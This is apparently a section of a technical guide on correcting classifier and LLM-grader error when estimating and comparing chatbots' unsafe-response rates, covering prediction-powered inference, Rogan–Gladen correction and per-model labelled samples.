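With the best λ, the classifier makes 500 human labels as useful as about 780 when the true rate is 2%, and about 2,500 when it is 40%. Without tuning, the estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone when the true rate is below about 3%. Chen and colleagues proved that, with large random samples, the tuned method is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. They also showed that Rogan–Gladen is less precise than both versions of prediction-powered inference. These simple margins are rough for rates near zero, so Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals on a log-odds scale.

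The gain from the tuned method depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and classifier labels:

variance = variance from human labels alone × (1 − ρ² × n / (n + m))

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends using a grader only if its ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. Yu and colleagues' classifier would have a ρ² of 0.84 at a true rate of 40%, 0.38 at 2% and 0.24 at 1%, so it can be very useful on a weak chatbot but nearly useless on a safe one.

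Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than the human labels alone. A grader that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses needs an accuracy of at least 85% when half of the responses are unsafe, which is the most favourable case. By their formula, it needs about 93% when 10% of responses are unsafe and 98% when 2% are. None of the seven large-model graders they tested on people's preferences between chatbots was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

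Chen and colleagues' test on similar data shows that correction matters but that a weak grader can add little. Two OpenAI models served as graders, predicting which of two chatbots people would prefer, for three pairs of chatbots with 414 to 494 comparisons each. The corrections used human labels for 10% of the comparisons. In three of the six combinations of grader and chatbot pair, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. Rogan–Gladen intervals almost always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide.

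The tuned method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. The ordinary formula, applied to the 41 to 49 human labels alone, would have given narrower intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so the graders added nothing useful here.

The best λ is hard to estimate from so few labels. Arawjo's software stabilises the estimate and does not calculate results from fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is much too low for rare harms, because at a true rate of 2%, a random sample of 15 has a 74% chance of containing no unsafe responses.

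In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the harmful rate, recall and false positive rate together. They keep recall and the false positive rate within ranges that the human labels make plausible, which adds a small bias but reduces random variation. The method's mean squared error was up to 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to 30% lower than the best alternative when they also grouped responses by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels. An encoder suits this grouping because it gives every response a score. Researchers can also use the encoder's scores instead of its labels in the prediction-powered formula.

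### Why each model needs its own labelled sample

When researchers compare models, the classifier's errors cancel only if its error rates are the same on every model. Suppose two chatbots are both unsafe 2% of the time, but the false positive rate is 2.7% on the first and 6% on the second, perhaps because the second discusses dangers at length when it refuses. The classifier reports 4.5% for the first and 7.8% for the second. With 10,000 responses from each, the 3.3-point difference has a margin of error of only 0.7 points, so it looks highly significant, and collecting more responses would make this false result look more certain.

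A grader can be equally accurate on two models and still report different unsafe rates for them when their true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are both unsafe half of the time, with a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The grader labels the first system unsafe 46% of the time and the second 60%. These figures imply a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. They also cite a real case in which two graders often labeled one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. They recommend reporting a grader's errors separately for each model and attack.

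Correcting two models' scores with classifier error rates measured on only one of them can make the comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the grader. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
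|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered with tuned λ, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen. The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (R − F was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). The tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the difference. In maths, the grader's quality did not differ significantly between the models, yet the shared correction produced a false difference between them. The task was grading exam answers, so the size of these errors may be different for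 safety ratings, but the same formulas apply.

A team therefore needs a random labelled sample from every model it wants to compare closely. Labelling 500 responses from each of ten models would take one rater about 36 hours at 26 seconds per response. Even then, the tuned method would give a margin of about 1.5 points on the difference between the two chatbots in the example. That margin is small enough to reject a false gap of 3 points, but too large to distinguish a chatbot that is unsafe 2% of the time from one that is unsafe 3% of the time.

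If both models answered the same requests, researchers can reduce the uncertainty by resampling requests in the bootstrap and keeping both models' responses to each request together. The formulas above don't apply directly if earlier results determine which responses people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

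### When a ranking survives without correction

If the classifier's recall (R) and false positive rate (F) are the same on both models, the reported gap between the models is the true gap multiplied by R − F. Apart from chance variation, the models stay in the correct order as long as R is higher than F. With Yu and colleagues' classifier, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 9.1 points.

If the error rates differ, the classifier ranks the models correctly only when the true gap between them is large enough to outweigh that difference. In the example with false positive rates of 2.7% and 6%, suppose the second chatbot is unsafe 2% of the time. The classifier would rank the first as less safe only if its true unsafe rate were above 5.5%. Researchers can repeat this calculation with the largest difference in error rates they consider plausible, and collect separate labels for models whose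 reported rates are too close to rank.

In the eight-grader comparison by Wan and colleagues, the two chatbots were too close under GCG for the graders to agree on their order. But every grader put refusal-direction ablation 58 to 91 points ahead of GCG, a gap too large for any plausible difference in error rates to reverse.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* relies on the same distinction, treating its graders as stable enough for relative grades despite their 37.9% false positive rate. It also warns that errors may vary across attacks, hazards and systems, so they may not cancel in every comparison. With R − F at 0.457, a true difference of 5 points between two systems would appear as 2.3 points. A 5-point difference between the systems' false positive rates could hide or reverse it.
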